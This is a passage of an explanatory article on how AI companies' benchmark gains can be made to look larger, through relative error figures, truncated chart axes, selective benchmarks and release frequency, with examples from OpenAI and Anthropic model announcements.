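The FrontierCode percentages refer to credit rather than tasks. OpenAI could truthfully have announced 22% more error-free answers, but that would have sounded much less impressive. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic would have had the more impressive percentage by reporting the increase in successes. A company can therefore get a large relative figure by counting failures when scores are high and successes when they are low. If the medical findings apply to AI, readers will tend to find such figures more persuasive than the point gains.

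The fall in errors is still a sensible measure for someone who has to deal with every wrong answer, as long as both error rates appear beside it.

### Truncated axes, chosen benchmarks and release dates

A truncated axis can exaggerate a gain without any change of scale. If a bar chart starts at 90%, the bar for a score of 95.2% is 63% taller than the bar for 93.2%, although the score is only 2% higher. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) lists truncated axes among the deceptive techniques that researchers have studied.

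Truncating the axis stretches every gap by the same factor, so a gain that looks twice as large as another still does when the axis starts at zero. A log-odds axis stretches some gaps more than others and can change which gain looks larger. Redrawing the chart from zero in the same units therefore removes the effect of truncation but not that of the scale. Other charts are simply wrong, such as one in OpenAI's GPT-5 launch presentation that showed a taller bar for 52.8% than for 69.1%.

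The choice of benchmarks also affects how large a gain appears, whichever scale is used. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 shows a gain of 16.7 points on FrontierCode but only 5.8 on OSWorld, the computer-use test. An article that mentioned only FrontierCode would make the improvement seem larger in percentage points, and converting that result to log-odds would not reveal the omission. Readers need the full list of results, preferably for a set of benchmarks that the company fixed before testing.

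How often a company releases models affects how large its capability gains appear, even with the same scale and benchmarks. Suppose two companies both improve by 12 index points a year, but one releases a model every year and the other every month. The first company's releases will show gains of 12 points each, while the second's will show gains of about one point. Comparing their best models at the start and end of the same year shows that they progressed equally fast.
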